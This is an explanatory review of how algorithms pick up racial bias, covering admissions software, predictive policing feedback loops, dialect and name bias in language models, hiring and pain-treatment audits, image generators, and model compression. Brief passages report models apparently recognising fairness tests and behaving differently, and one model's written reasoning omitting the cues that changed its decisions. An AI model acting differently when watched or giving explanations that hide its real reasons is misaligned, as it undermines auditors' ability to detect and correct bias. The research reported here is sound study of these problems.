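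The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then gave women and ethnic-minority applicants worse scores regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of the school's roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer there, discovered this by chance in 1986. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how he walked past an open office door, saw the program on a screen and asked the administrator to change one applicant's details. Higher scores were worse, and the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which was good enough for an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman. The administrator, who had raised concerns two years earlier, told him that race counted much more heavily than sex.

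Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the finding and had revised its procedures (Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988)).

Franglen fitted the program by hand, whereas a modern system would search for the best fit automatically, but the selectors' past gradings serve as the labels in both cases. According to the editorial, the program copied the prejudice that was already there and added none of its own. The school had hoped the program would make selection more consistent, and it applied the selectors' prejudice more consistently than they could have themselves. Anyone who tested the program against the selectors' gradings would see a correlation of 90–95% as a success.

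The make-up of the student body did not reveal the problem either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better. But nobody could tell how either school treated its applicants without knowing who had applied. The program did make the discrimination unusually easy to prove, because anyone using it could change an applicant's race and see the score change. Collier later said the case was different because it put a number on the part that racist people had played.

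### Police records

Police records depend on the actions of officers as well as offenders. Predictive policing software uses these records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. One system in Chicago used location and arrest data to compile a "heat list" of about 400 people. In 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the list who had no violent record, to warn him against committing further crimes.

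Some of the records used in such systems come from unlawful policing. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing during periods of documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal police practice. In nine of them, data from those periods had been available to the systems. Chicago's data went directly into its predictive system. In Maricopa County, Arizona, too little information was public for the researchers to assess the risk properly.

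Police misconduct can make records understate or overstate crime. Richardson and colleagues describe reports from New York that commanders had talked victims out of filing complaints to keep serious crime figures low, and that other officers had planted drugs to meet arrest quotas. A court can order a police force to change its conduct, but the old records remain in the database. The study shows that many systems could have learned from tainted data. It did not examine the systems' forecasts, so it cannot show how much the data changed them.

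In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tried to measure the effect in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a model of the city's population. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other areas.

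The researchers then ran Oakland's drug-crime records through an algorithm that PredPol, a leading vendor, had published. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would have led police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported PredPol's reply that its product did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Others asked whether the findings applied to a product that learned from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

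PredPol's reply is the more serious objection. The simulation is good evidence about offences that police mostly discover themselves, but weaker evidence about burglary or car theft, which victims usually report. Lum and Isaac note, however, that people's willingness to report crime also varies with how much they trust the police.

The Markup (2021) observed that the Oakland study also did not use forecasts PredPol had actually issued. Two years after that study, PredPol's founders published research using data from Los Angeles. They said the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the areas to patrol. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts in this respect, but it does not show that either was unbiased, since analysts often work from the same records.

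### How patrols generate their own evidence

Forecasts can also influence the records that the software learns from next. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the record lists 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B because police used to patrol A more heavily. Each day the police choose one district at random, with a probability equal to its share of the record, and they discover crime at the same rate wherever they go. On average, district A gets 60% of the patrols and 60% of the new discoveries. After 100 more discoveries, the expected record is 120 crimes in A and 80 in B, so A's expected share is still 60% even though only half of the crime happens there.

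*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn of red and black balls. Drawing a red ball sends the patrol to A, and a discovery there adds another red ball. Black balls do the same for B. If A and B have equal crime, the long-run share of red balls settles at a random value from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 red and 40 black, that distribution has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. One city might end up at 57% and another at 64%, and neither would tend towards 50%.

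Sending every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime is much worse. All new discoveries then come from District A, so after 100 of them the record is 160 to 40 and A's share is 80%. After 900 it is 960 to 40, or 96%. A's share keeps climbing towards 100%, even though the districts have equal crime. Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol as working more like this, with officers going each day to the areas with the highest forecasts.

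They also prove that allocating patrols in proportion to recorded crime eventually fails if crime rates differ even slightly. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% of the time in the other, the second district eventually gets every patrol.

The drift towards the busier district may take a very long time. On average, that district's count of records grows in proportion to the other district's count raised to the power 1.1, the ratio of the two crime rates. If both districts start with 50 records, the busier one needs a combined total of about 7,200 records to reach a 60% share, and more than a trillion to reach 90%. Larger differences in crime and discarding old records both speed up the drift. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days with figures from Oakland, removing 1% of the balls from the urn each day. The simulation moved towards sending all patrols to the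 busier of two districts, although its actual share of the crime was 56.7%.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the busier Oakland district gets about 60% of patrols in the long run under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive. That is close to the correct 56.7%, but the result assumes that residents of both districts report crime in proportion to how much occurs.

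The researchers also found that police could break the loop by having the software ignore some of their discoveries. If district A gets 60% of the patrols and district B gets 40%, the software keeps each discovery in A with a probability of 40% and each discovery in B with a probability of 60%. If both districts have equal crime, they then add discoveries to the record at the same rate, since 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6.

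The evidence for runaway feedback comes from mathematics and simulation. Lum and Isaac also produced a loop in their Oakland simulation by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The strength of the effect in a real city depends on how many recorded crimes the police discover themselves and whether more patrols lead to more discoveries.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

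Patrol records are one example of selective labels, which arise when a decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. An employer sees the work of only the people it hires. A score that predicts reoffending, such as COMPAS, can be trained only on the outcomes of people whom the authorities released.

A lending model trained only on approved applicants may be wrong about everyone else, and the error can favour either group. Suppose loan officers used to approve applicants from group B only if they made an exceptional impression at interview, and the files do not record interviews. The group B borrowers in the files will have repaid unusually well for people with their incomes and credit histories. The model will then overestimate how likely other group B applicants with similar incomes and credit histories are to repay. A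 racial difference in past decisions therefore does not show on its own which way the labels will skew the model.

Selective labels also make some mistakes much harder to correct than others. A lender that wrongly approves someone sees the default, but it never learns that a person it wrongly rejected would have repaid. Suppose a lender tries ten borrowers from each of many small communities, and the true default rate is 10% in all of them. By chance, about 7% of the communities will produce three or more defaults. If the lender stops lending there, it will never find out that those communities are as reliable as the rest. If it had started with 100 borrowers from each, the chance of a given community showing a default rate of 30% or more would have been less than one in a million. A group with few past borrowers is thus more likely to get an undeserved bad reputation, and a lender that responds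 by no longer lending to the group won't gather the data that would correct the mistake.

### When recorded differences are real

Some recorded differences reflect real differences in outcomes, and leaving them out of a model would make its predictions worse. In the hospital study, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients. A label that made the two groups look equally healthy would have been wrong and would have given Black patients fewer places in the programme.

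Developers of a model that predicts arrests must decide whether to include a person's neighbourhood. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the right choice depends on why neighbourhoods differ. Their reasoning also applies to speeding tickets. Suppose Ana and Ben each got two tickets last year. Police in Ana's district ticket one in five instances of speeding, and police in Ben's ticket one in ten, so Ana probably sped about 10 times and Ben about 20. Drivers in both districts speed 12 times a year on average. People's behaviour tends to move back towards the average, so a reasonable forecast for next year is halfway between each driver's figure and 12.

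| | Ana (heavily policed district) | Ben (lightly policed district) |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets last year | 2 | 2 |
| Likely instances of speeding last year | 10 | 20 |
| Forecast speeding next year | 11 | 16 |
| Forecast tickets next year | 2.2 | 1.6 |

A model that uses the district to predict tickets will correctly predict more for Ana. But anyone who reads its score as a measure of dangerous driving will wrongly conclude that she is the greater risk. Without the district, the model would give both drivers the same score, which would also be wrong as a measure of dangerous driving, but less so.

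Now suppose that drivers in Ana's district really do speed more, 24 times a year on average. Ana's forecast rises to 17, above Ben's 16, so including the district puts the two drivers in the right order.

The researchers found the same pattern with data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Since nobody knows who actually reoffended, they simulated future crimes under a range of assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to offending among people with the same age and number of past arrests. Leaving out neighbourhood gave better predictions of crime when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people from elsewhere, while including it gave better predictions when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

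Arrest data reflect both offending and enforcement, so finding out which assumption is right requires a separate measure of behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for how much people sped. They also cite research in Seattle that used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did. For many other crimes no such measure exists, so developers have to assume how much of the recorded difference reflects a real difference in offending.

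## Racial bias learned from web text and images

Hospitals, police forces and admissions staff produced the labels in those cases, whereas a language model gets its labels from text people post online. It can therefore learn the connections writers make between a racial group and crime or laziness, even if no one has recorded a decision about a particular person.

### Learning prejudice by predicting words

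A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In training, the penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. Suppose a phrase about a racial group appears 1,000 times in the training data, and the next word is "lazy" 30 times and "clever" 10 times. The average penalty is smallest if the model gives "lazy" a probability of 3% and "clever" 1%, so a model that treated the two words as equally likely would have a higher penalty. The penalty is calculated the same way whether the writers were sincere, joking or quoting someone they disagreed with.

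Few phrases recur 1,000 times in identical form, so the model also generalises from similar passages. It can learn associations with a way of writing even from text that never mentions race. For example, people online sometimes parody African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, in which "be" can mark something as habitual. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, give these parodies as an example of the stereotypes about its speakers in web text.

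Developers filter web text before training, partly to remove abuse. A filter that looks for particular words can remove whole topics, because a page where someone describes being called a slur also contains the slur. Filters can also remove text in African American English, which software sometimes mistakes for hate speech. Suppose 100 documents in 10,000 are in the dialect, and a filter discards 40% of those but only 5% of the rest. The dialect's share then falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

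*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and attributes this low share partly to filters that disproportionately remove it. The filters' effect is hard to judge without knowing the share before filtering.

Next-word training produces a model that continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers usually train it further on human preferences. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people consistently reject insults about Black people, the chatbot will produce fewer such insults.

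This feedback can correct only what the raters see. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, reward models often even give lower scores to text in African American English.

Researchers distinguish overt prejudice, which appears when someone asks a model about a racial group by name, from covert prejudice. Covert prejudice appears only in how the model's output changes when a dialect, a name or some other cue suggests a person's race.

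### The dialect experiments

Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method used to study human attitudes, in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers placed each text in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word.

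For each adjective, the score is the average over all pairs of

log(probability after the African American English text / probability after the standard English text)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after one version and 0.1% after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. Because people who write in different dialects often write about different things, the researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

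Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all of which newer models have since replaced. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In surveys published in 1933 and 1951, American students also had those three among their top five adjectives for African Americans. Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than those in any of the human surveys. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explicitly about African Americans, the strongest associations were all positive.

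Dialect also affected the models' decisions. When the models matched writers to jobs, the jobs least associated with African American English included professor, psychologist and economist, while the most associated included cook, soldier and guard. In a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In a second trial, where the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. These rates are a poor guide to real sentences because courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, but the texts in each matched pair differed only in dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general penalty for non-standard writing could not explain the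 stereotypes.

The researchers studied the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor, GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), of the adjectives each model associated most strongly with the group.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, mentioned by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

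Overt associations were much more positive in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-3, but the change in covert ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Larger models showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that preference training hides the racism without removing it. However, GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in ways other than preference training, so comparing the two was not a controlled experiment.

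### Repeating the tests on later models

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on how preference training affects covert and overt racial associations. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3 8B with three preference methods, using a dataset of human judgements about which answers were more helpful or less harmful. Covert associations barely changed under any method, while overt ones changed more. Preference training also had little effect on covert associations in a second model, Mistral 7B.

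Because the covert associations were present before preference training and survived it, they must come from the earlier training on text. This study comes as close as any dialect study here to tracing the bias to its source, but it identifies a stage of training, not particular documents. Barnhart and colleagues also translated the preference data into African American English, in case the models had seen too little of it. Training on the translation moved some associations towards the dialect but left the overall pattern in place.

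Llama 3 associated African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. This differed from the pattern Hofmann and colleagues had found. In the tests with unmatched tweets, though, almost every model linked African American English to less prestigious jobs.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models from 2024 rated tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, they gave the standard English versions higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones, though most of these gaps were small or moderate. Showing the two versions side by side generally widened the gaps, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants might therefore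 get more biased results than one who asks it to score them one at a time.

In the side-by-side test, stating each tweet's dialect made the bias worse in two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting the earlier finding that models are less prejudiced when race is explicit. But the two tests are not equivalent, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group and showed the model no dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and showed the text as well. Both teams used the same 2,019 tweets, so the later experiment extends the finding to newer models but not to other kinds of writing.

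### Names on job applications

Most hiring audits use an applicant's name to signal race. Economists developed the method by sending employers identical applications under different names. In one such experiment, with about 83,000 applications to large US companies, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave a similar test to 14 language models. Each model considered 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings and decided whether to offer each person a phone interview. The applicants in each pair differed only by name. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, chose only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, close to the human figure.

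Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, although the evidence for two of these was weak, and four showed no clear difference.

| Model | Interview rate for white-sounding names minus rate for Black-sounding names, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (not significant) |
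| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps in the same direction in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. With simple prompts that warned against discrimination, the models they tested treated Black and white applicants almost alike. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 percentage points to 11.

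The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names would not have solved the problem, because models also favoured applicants in a historically Black college's alumni group.

A more recent audit found almost no racial difference. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. They chose their main test before collecting data. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests.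 The models scored job applicants with Black-sounding names 0.05 points higher than those with white-sounding names. They shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often, a difference well within the range expected by chance. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of race.

The loan decisions also showed no significant racial difference. But the loan ranking test was less precise than the job ranking test, and could have missed a penalty as large as one that an earlier study of charitable aid reported.

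Models may behave differently when a prompt is obviously a test. When four candidates had identical applications but different names, the models ranked them equally every time. Asked the purpose of the request, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, and the models then described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

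These results may differ from those of Karvonen and Marks because the newer models are less biased, or because the short prompts did not bring out a bias that a company description would reveal. Testing the newer models with the longer prompts would help settle this.

Measured bias also depends on the form of the output. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them older, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. The models consistently gave men higher estimates than women, but racial differences varied from model to model. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) finds name-related differences mainly in the evaluative wording of résumé summaries. Such a summary could influence a recruiter even if the model never makes a hiring decision.

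### Pain treatment

US doctors have long undertreated pain in Black patients, and language models could inherit this bias. An early test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found that their treatment decisions differed by the patient's race and gender. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 newer models in 24 configurations. They gave each model the same cases, with the patient's race and sex either stated or suggested by a name, and asked it to rate the pain and choose a treatment.

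None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. When the researchers corrected within each configuration, six differences remained significant, and all favoured Black patients. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. One configuration of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

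The evidence on pain ratings is strong because the researchers could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point on the 50 cases written by clinicians. However, they could not rule out differences of up to about 16 points in how often models offered opioids. They also repeated the same prompts and found that changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than asking again. The choice of model mattered far more, with the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for a white man ranging from 6% to 93% across models.

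These results do not show that medical AI in general is free of bias. Young and Matthews cite another audit in which the accuracy of 12 models on medical questions differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups.

### Do models mirror their data?

GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for white-sounding names fits the common claim that models reproduce the prejudices in their data. If "data" means text from a society whose employers still tend to favour white applicants, that claim does not explain why later models prefer Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues suggest that preference training and similar methods first made models overcorrect, and that improved methods then brought them closer to neutrality. They did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the same model before and after such training. Their account of the change over time also relies on a single model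 from 2023.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in the company descriptions were prompting models to favour Black applicants, but the gap was about as large after they removed those phrases. In open-weight models, they could nearly eliminate the gap by neutralising the internal signals that correlated with race and gender. This is good evidence that the models were using those signals, though it doesn't show which training examples led them to do so.

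Human preference judgements are also training data, so Yann LeCun's view that systems are biased when their data are biased could still be right, but only if "data" covers every stage of training. Knowing what prejudices the web contains is not enough to predict even the direction of a model's bias.

Different cues can also produce opposite biases in one model. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black-sounding names in Gao and colleagues' audit, yet in Kondapally and colleagues' tests it rated African American English as less intelligent and less articulate. The model could therefore favor a Black applicant because of her name but rate her lower if she writes in African American English.

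### Who appears in generated images

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, and can pick up associations between race and occupation from them. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company began secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object that this made the outputs look more diverse but left the bias in the model. They also note that nobody can yet work out which training data would produce a chosen mix of outputs.

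Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, audited three newer generators with prompts that did not mention race but used an occupation, a place or a surname as a proxy for it. A prompt might ask for a software developer, a person from Baltimore or a person with the last name Charles. The design had 50 prompts for each type of proxy and 100 images per prompt, for a total of 15,000 images from each generator.

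The people in the images do not exist and have no true race, so the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort them by apparent race. On a sample of 300 images, Gemini's labels agreed with two human reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. Agreement was much lower for the Hispanic category, which makes those results unreliable.

The researchers then compared the images for each prompt with US census figures for that occupation, place or surname. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If the census figures are 60% white, 20% Black, 10% Asian and 10% Hispanic, and the images are 80%, 5%, 10% and 5%, the differences are 20, 15, 0 and 5 points. The distance is then 0.20, which means a fifth of the images would have to change category to match the census.

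The average distance from the census was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, though Stable Diffusion produced the widest range of skin tones. All three generators underrepresented Black people relative to the census. Imagen did so on every prompt for which the census share was above 5%, and Gemini classified only 172 of Imagen's images as Black. In all three, the images classified as Black resembled one another more than those in other groups did, which may be a sign of stereotyping.

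Mucher and colleagues examined only outputs, so the disparity could come from the training images, their captions, the filtering or later adjustments. Its size also depends on the population used for comparison. Stable Diffusion produced a much higher share of Asian faces than the US population has, but its output was closer to the makeup of the world's population.

Matching the census exactly might still be the wrong goal for an image generator. About 5% of US lawyers are Black. If a generator reproduced that share, a pupil who asked for six pictures of a lawyer would have a 74% chance of seeing no Black lawyers. A school might prefer a more equal mix, while someone illustrating a report on the legal profession might want the current one. Mucher and colleagues leave that choice to the institutions that use the generators.

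## What model design and settings add to faults in the data

The people who build and run a model make choices that can widen or narrow a racial disparity even when the training data stay the same. A June 2020 argument was partly about how much those choices matter. It concerned an upsampling tool, which sharpens a picture by filling in missing detail, that had turned a blurred Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun held that systems are biased when their data are biased, and he blamed the tool's training photographs, a collection called FlickFaceHQ in which most of the faces are white. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected to reducing the harms of machine learning to bias in datasets.

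Zajko (2020) reports in *Conservative AI and social inequality* that hundreds of people joined in. Some defended LeCun's technical explanation, while others accused him of ignoring scholars, many of them Black, who had looked beyond datasets for years. Zajko notes that participants meant different things by "bias". He also thinks that blaming the data can deflect responsibility by placing the source of the problem outside AI.

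Stinson separates the question of where in a system a bias is located from the question of who is responsible for it, which the argument had treated as one. A developer who picks a mostly white dataset is responsible for that choice even if nothing else in the system is wrong. LeCun could therefore be right about where the bias is located, and developers could still be responsible for it.

An experiment can test the claim about where the bias lies. LeCun described half of the test when he said that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on Senegalese faces. His prediction is plausible and, if correct, would show that the data matter. The other half of the test is to keep the data the same and change the system.

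Many sharp faces produce the same picture when blurred, so an upsampling tool has to choose among them. Suppose that 70% of the training faces that fit a certain blurred picture are white and 30% are Black. A tool that always returns the most common kind of face will return a white one every time, while one that picks a fitting face at random will do so 70% of the time. Both tools learned from the same faces, so the 30-percentage-point difference comes from their design.

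### Shrinking a model

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021) that bias comes from a model's design as well as its data, and that some designs do less harm than others. The best-documented example is compression, which makes a model small enough to run on a phone or another cheap device. One method, pruning, deletes many of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Another, quantization, stores the weights less precisely, for example in 8 bits, which allow only 256 different values.

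In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained models to judge whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. They used the same photographs for every model and trained 30 models at each level of pruning, so that chance differences between training runs would not mislead them. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%.

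The errors rose unevenly. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. In the table, a false positive is a person the model wrongly classifies as blond.

| | Full model | 95% of weights removed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
| False positive rate, women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6% |
| False negative rate, men | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |
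| False negative rate, women | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |
| All errors, older men | 2.50% | 3.73% | 49% |
| All errors, younger men | 2.28% | 2.46% | 8% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first two rows and conclude that compression sacrifices rare groups to preserve overall performance. The false negatives and total errors fit that conclusion less well. False negatives rose more for women than for men, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The difference between older and younger men is clearer. Compression must have caused these changes, because the photographs were the same throughout, but it did not always hurt the rarer group most.

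The researchers also looked for photographs on which compression changed the models' usual answer. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than a percentage point but changed the usual answer on 3,229 photographs. Uncommon kinds of people were over-represented in these photographs, and even the full models did far worse on them than on the rest. One possible reason is that some weights help only with unusual cases. Deleting those weights has little effect on average accuracy, so a developer who checks only the average will not notice the loss.

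This experiment was about sex and age, and there is less evidence on race. The survey *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) describes a study in which quantized face-recognition models showed less racial bias when developers used synthetic faces instead of real ones in the quantization step. In another study the survey covers, pruning increased bias, and training the pruned network further to learn from another model's outputs removed only part of the increase.

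The amount of compression matters too. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that bias rose substantially for some protected attributes when 95% to 99.5% of the weights were removed. This is a reason to test a heavily compressed model again by group rather than assume that the full model's results still apply.

### Stopping early and adding noise

Hooker names two other choices that can reduce accuracy for underrepresented groups: how long to train, and whether to use differential privacy.

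Training lowers the average loss in small steps. In the earlier blood-test example, 90% of the data came from group A and 10% from group B. Suppose the model now has a separate cutoff for each group, and both cutoffs start 10 units from their best values. Group A has nine times as much influence on the average, so a step might move A's cutoff 18% of the remaining distance to its best value, but B's only 2%.

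After 10 steps, group A's cutoff is off by 1.4 units and group B's by 8.2. After 100 steps, A's is almost exact and B's is off by 1.3 units. A developer who stops training when the average has nearly levelled off may therefore stop too soon for group B. However, with longer training, a model can begin to memorise individual examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new people.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model and adds random noise, so that an outsider cannot confidently tell whether the model learned from that record. The noise must be large enough to hide one person, whether they belong to a large group or a small one.

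Suppose a hospital wants the average of some measurement in two groups, one of 900 people and one of 100, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 15. The standard errors of the averages are 0.5 and 1.5. To protect privacy, the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 300 to each group's total. Dividing by the number of people gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.33 in the larger group's average and 3 in the smaller group's. The combined standard errors are √(0.5² + 0.33²) = 0.6 and √(1.5² + 3²) = 3.4. The noise raises the larger group's standard error by a fifth and more than doubles the smaller group's.

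Reducing the noise makes it easier to identify people in a dataset, especially those who are unusual in it. Stinson gives the example of people with disabilities, who risk either being identified or having their data blurred so much that the data no longer represent them.

### Rules that disadvantage a group without faulty data

Stinson rejects the view of some engineers that calling an algorithm biased is a category mistake because an algorithm is just mathematics. She points out that computer scientists usually use "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, and the same rules can be harmless in one task and unfair in another. Alphabetical order is a fair way to divide people among the queues at a conference desk, but when it is used to hand out something scarce, it favours people called Abrahams over people called Zhang, as it did when the Toronto school boards ran short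 of teachers.

The argument depends on that definition of "algorithm". Someone who uses the word only for the mathematical procedure can accept everything Stinson says about Toronto and still deny that algorithms are biased. Under either definition, the school boards had no faulty data to repair but could have changed the rule.

Stinson's second example is k-means, a standard method for sorting data into a chosen number of clusters. It places the cluster centres to minimise the total distance between the data points and their nearest centres. A planner could use the same principle to place two clinics along a road where a large group has 100 people at kilometre 0 and 100 at kilometre 10, and a small group has 10 people at kilometre 30.

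| Clinics at | Average distance, large group | Average distance, small group | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km and 10 km | 0 km | 20 km | 200 km |
| 0 km and 30 km | 5 km | 0 km | 1,000 km |

Minimising total travel distance puts both clinics among the larger group and leaves everyone in the smaller group 20 kilometres from care, even though the addresses are complete and correct. A planner who minimised the average distance for the worse-served group would choose the second plan, although total travel would be much greater. Stinson cites researchers who made a similar change to k-means and found that each group then got its own cluster.

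A real case involved class rather than race. When the UK cancelled school-leaving exams in 2020 because of COVID-19, an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades using each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not predict one for a current pupil, however good that pupil's own record was. The adjustment tended to favour private-school pupils over state-school pupils.

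Stinson argues that the fault lay in how tightly the model tied each pupil to the school's history, not in the exam records, which covered every school and were arguably less biased than teachers' grades. A model like this would also hold back talented pupils from any racial group concentrated in schools with poor past results.

### Is it still a data problem?

LeCun's defenders can reasonably answer much of this evidence by saying that design choices mostly enlarge imbalances already in the data. Hooker and colleagues write that compression "amplifies existing algorithmic bias". If the two groups in the blood-test example were the same size, each training step would correct both cutoffs equally, and privacy noise would blur both averages equally.

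But the same reasoning applies to the design, because with enough training steps the gap between the two cutoffs would also disappear, even though 90% of the data still came from group A. When a disparity occurs only if the data is imbalanced and the design handles that imbalance badly, fixing either one prevents the disparity, so neither is the sole cause.

Data can be imbalanced without being faulty. About 4% of people in England and Wales are Black, so a dataset that matched the population would contain about 24 other people for every Black person. The smaller group has little influence because the designer chose to maximise average accuracy, which Stinson points out is not required. LeCun's claim covers such cases only if "biased data" includes accurate data about a minority.

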